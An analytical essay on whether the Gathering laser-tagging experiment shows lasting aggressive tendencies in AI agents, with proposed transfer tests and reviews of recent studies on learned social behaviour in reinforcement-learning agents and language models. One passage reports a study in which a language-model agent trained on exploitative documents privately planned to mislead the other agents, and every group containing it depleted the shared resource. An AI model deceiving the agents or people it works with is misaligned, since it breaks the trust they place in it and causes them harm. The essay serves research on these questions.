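All the agents could fire a laser, and the experiment measured how often they did so at different respawn and removal times. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly Media therefore went too far in the opposite direction from the headlines when he argued that the experiment tells us "nothing at all". His reason, given in *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay* (Loukides, 2017), was that it isn't surprising that an AI fires a laser in a game that allows it, but the firing rate also depended on the two times.

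To get from this result to a claim about what AI is like, one needs four premises:

1. Agents trained under scarcity tag more.
2. Tagging is aggression.
3. The tendency would persist in other situations.
4. Other AI systems share it.

**Agents trained under scarcity tag more.** The evidence for this is good, because beam use rose across a range of separately trained agents. The main doubt is that the measure counts shots, not hits, and an agent loses less by firing idly when there are few apples to collect.

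Calling tagging "aggression" is reasonable if the word means removing a rival to take what it would have had. Leibo and colleagues use it in roughly this way, as a label for beam use. In everyday speech, aggression also implies an intent to hurt or threaten someone, and the experiment provides no evidence of that.

The agents may not have treated the rival as another player. A network might learn to fire at anything that tends to take apples. Researchers could test this by replacing the rival with a simple machine that removes apples as it moves along a fixed track. If the agents fired at it just as often, "clearing an obstacle" would describe their behaviour as well as "attacking a rival" does.

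The sweep provides no direct evidence that **the tendency would persist in other situations**, because the researchers measured each agent's beam use in the setting where it had trained. But the matches for the payoff tables, described earlier, often put agents into unfamiliar settings.

The payoffs suggest that some difference between the groups carried over to new settings. If both groups had behaved identically in a new setting, R, P, S and T would all have been equal. Many of the tables were social dilemmas, in which R is higher than P, so the groups must have behaved differently there. But the payoffs don't show how. The defectors may still have fired more, or they may have been better at waiting for apples. Counting shots in the same matches could have settled this, but the paper reports only rewards.

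Any system that learns from its own reward may learn to remove a competitor if doing so takes little effort and it gains enough from the competitor's absence. This prediction is about the situation, and it can hold even if AI systems share no aggressive disposition. The same learning method produced agents that were peaceful in Gathering when apples were plentiful and agents that hunted together in Wolfpack.

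Such an inference is especially weak for language models, because a single sentence in the prompt can change their responses, as it seemed to change GPT-4o's in Masumori and Ikegami's test.

### The case for taking the result seriously

The experiment gives some grounds for concern, even though the argument fails as a proof. Agents learned to tag although nobody rewarded them for it or told them to do it. So a system may learn to attack even if its designer has checked that it is never rewarded for attacking.

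Loukides recommends not giving AI agents guns. Taking away the beam would end tagging in Gathering, but an agent can often harm others with an ordinary action. A wolf in Wolfpack deprives its partner of a reward by making the kill too early, and agents in the commons game ruin a patch for everyone by eating its last apples.

Training conditions also have lasting effects. A policy consists of the values stored in a network, which don't reset when the agent moves to a new environment. In the commons game, for example, tagging first developed during a shortage and continued after the shortage ended, although it was still worthwhile then.

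Leibo and colleagues limit their model to habit because researchers regard the type of learning it uses as a leading candidate for explaining how animals form habits. This limit rules out reading the agents' behaviour as a plan or a betrayal.

The blog post, by contrast, compares the agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, and says they learn to "behave rationally". Defence in Depth's *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017) took up this description, contrasting the agents' "rational" decisions about individual gain with the reasons humans fight. Morris objected that real people aren't so consistently rational, and doubted that the games could help explain human systems such as the economy.

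Habit is the better description, because the agents act on stored estimates and do not reason about each other. It also makes persistence more plausible. A rational agent should stop attacking as soon as it no longer benefits, while a habit can continue until new experience changes it. The limit stated in the paper therefore weakens the claim that the agents scheme, but an agent trained under scarcity might still go on firing where apples are plentiful.

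### Moving agents between scarce and plentiful worlds

The most direct test is to train some agents where apples are scarce and others where they are plentiful, then measure how often each group shoots in both worlds. The table shows three possible results, with invented rates of shots per 100 steps.

| What firing depends on | Trained scarce, tested scarce | Trained scarce, tested plentiful | Trained plentiful, tested scarce | Trained plentiful, tested plentiful |
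|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the current world | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Both | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The 2017 sweep measured only the first and last of these four cases. Those two cases are the same in every row, so we can't use the sweep to tell a lasting tendency from a response to the current supply of apples.

With all four numbers, we can estimate how much each influence matters. In the bottom row, agents trained under scarcity fire 15 more shots than the others when apples are scarce and 6 more when they are plentiful, an average of 10.5. Switching from plentiful to scarce apples adds 12 shots for the agents trained under scarcity and 3 for the others, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the full difference of 18 shots between the two cases that the sweep measured.

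For a fair test, the researchers would have to switch off learning and random exploration, since both could change how often an agent fires. Every agent should also face the same scripted partner. Otherwise, agents trained under scarcity might fire more only because their usual partners fire back. The researchers should count hits as well as shots, and repeat the training several times for each group.

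They could then switch learning back on and see how long the difference lasts. If agents trained with scarce apples took 50 episodes to become as peaceful as agents trained with plentiful apples, their habit of firing would be weak. If they were still firing after 20,000 episodes, it would be reasonable to call the habit a disposition, at least within Gathering.

No published study appears to have done this with Gathering. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about behavior in other games. A Gathering network has learned from pictures of apples, walls and one rival, so its response to a very different picture could be almost arbitrary.

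### New partners

If a tendency belongs to the agent, it should also persist when the other player changes. Each agent in Gathering learned alongside another learning agent, so its policy may have suited only that kind of player.

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) shows that the effect of a learned policy can depend on the agents it is partnered with. In this study, cooperators learned to move towards richer patches of a resource, which made them gather in clusters. An index of clustering was 24.7 when only the cooperators learned, but 7.9 when defectors learned at the same rate. The researchers then paired the same learned defector policies with cooperators that had trained with randomly moving defectors, and the effect reversed.

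Melting Pot, the suite of multi-agent games mentioned earlier, routinely tests agents with unfamiliar partners. In a contest based on it, 23 teams submitted agents, which played in 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which Leibo co-authored, used the results to estimate the agents' prosocial abilities, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions.

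They started from labels showing which abilities each scenario demands. Their model predicts an agent's score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each ability. If the scenario demands an ability, the number is the agent's estimated chance of having it. Otherwise, the number is the agent's "base chance", which is the same for all abilities. If an agent has a base chance of 0.95 and a 0.6 chance of having reciprocity, its predicted score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that demands no abilities, and 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44, in one that demands only reciprocity.

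This approach treats an ability as something that should show up wherever a situation calls for it, which is closer to a disposition than a single firing rate is. Its estimates for reciprocity and convention-following were higher for some low-scoring entries than for some high-scoring ones. The high scorers did especially well where no prosocial ability was needed, and the winner used a hand-written policy for the particular games.

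However, the estimates depend on the labels. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism had identical labels in all 51 scenarios, so the method could not distinguish between them. Tešić and colleagues also did not model how the physical environment affects the agents. To study scarcity with this method, researchers would need scenarios that have the same partners but differ in how fast apples return.

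### Other learning methods

If scarcity or a shared resource leads to conflict only with certain learning methods, the behaviour can't be a general property of AI. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tested a method called Emergent Trust Learning in a grid world where agents harvest from shared tiles. The agents still earned rewards only for what they collected themselves, but with this method they learned to hold back when the environment showed signs of stress, and more of the resource remained at the end of an episode. The same selfish reward can lead to more or less destructive behaviour, depending on how agents learn from it.

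*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a harvesting game like the commons game. Agents with built-in preferences for altruism and fairness collected apples at an almost constant rate throughout an episode. Agents trained with either of two comparison methods collected fewer as the episode went on, because they had left hardly any apples. This is weaker evidence about learning methods, since the built-in preferences change what the agents are trying to achieve.

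Neither experiment gave results for tagging in Gathering. Repeating the original sweep with several learning methods would show whether beam use rises with scarcity under all of them, and by a similar amount.

### Training that carries over in language models

The best recent evidence that social behaviour can carry over comes from language models, which can recognise a similar situation even when the rules and wording change. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on examples of cooperative reasoning in a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and loses 3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gains 6 and its victim loses 6. Greed and fear are therefore both 3.

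The examples used five stories, including climate policy and a pandemic. In three new stories, including a trade war, one trained agent raised the cooperation rate of a five-member team from 24.8 to 62.2 percent. The researchers then placed 100 trained agents in Sugarscape, a grid world where agents need two resources and must trade to survive. They gave these agents and 100 untrained ones the same prompt to act as exploiters.

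| Result in Sugarscape | Trained agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trades | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Survival | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |

Hsing and colleagues conclude that training instilled a disposition. The result is striking because the agents had never trained in Sugarscape and their prompt pushed them towards exploitation. But some of the improvement may come from better negotiation. The training examples taught persuasion as well as cooperation, and in the original game, one trained agent raised cooperation to only 38 percent when it could state its vote but not argue for it.

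These agents were also trained very differently from those in Gathering. The researchers selected examples in which the agent cooperated and gave principled reasons, whatever its opponent did, to try to teach a general tendency to cooperate. The agents in Gathering learned only which actions led to apples. To find out whether ordinary competition has a similar effect, researchers could train the same model on its own score in a game with scarce resources and then test it in Sugarscape.

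Harmful tendencies can carry over too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum posts about how people use AI. The documents for each copy described the same tasks but different motives. Most users wanted to help others in one version and to exploit them in another. The training did not include practice at any game.

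The models then played a trust game. A model starts with $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return part of it. When the other player had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, models trained on the exploitative documents sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In this case, the models distrusted people rather than avoiding risk in general.

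Kumar and colleagues also tested groups of five agents that shared a resource. When one of the five had trained on the exploitative documents, all 15 groups used up the resource within 12 months. In every run, that agent made a private plan in the first month to mislead the others. When that agent had instead trained on documents about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups preserved the resource.

This is strong evidence that what a model learns in one context can change how it treats others elsewhere. Even so, the models' behavior varied with the recipient. After ten generous exchanges, the distrustful models sent $7.3 to an ordinary person but only $3.7 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. With no record of past exchanges, they sent more than the original model did, even though they expressed less trust in a questionnaire. A second model, OLMo, showed many of the same effects, but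 its more trusting version was the one that sent more to the unreliable device.

The documents also gave the models a reason for distrust. After reading that most users exploit others, a model may expect to lose its money, so its behaviour could come from that belief rather than from a preference for causing harm. Agents trained in Gathering had no such description of other players.

Good behaviour in a group does not necessarily last once the group changes. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models played ten rounds of a game in which each player decides how much to give to a common pot. In the baseline condition, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Adding one programmed player that always gave everything almost stopped the decline. The models then played one round with nine strangers and no such player. Most returned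 to self-interest, and the earlier conditions had no significant main effect.

Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had complied with their surroundings rather than adopted a norm. But the models' networks never changed during the game, and each model kept only a short summary of its beliefs for the last round. The test shows that this summary did not produce lasting generosity. Training had changed the Gathering agents' networks over millions of steps, so their habits could be harder to shift. Researchers could test whether that difference matters by training one set of language models on the rewards from a scarce game, letting another set only play it and keep notes, and then moving both to a plentiful game with strangers.
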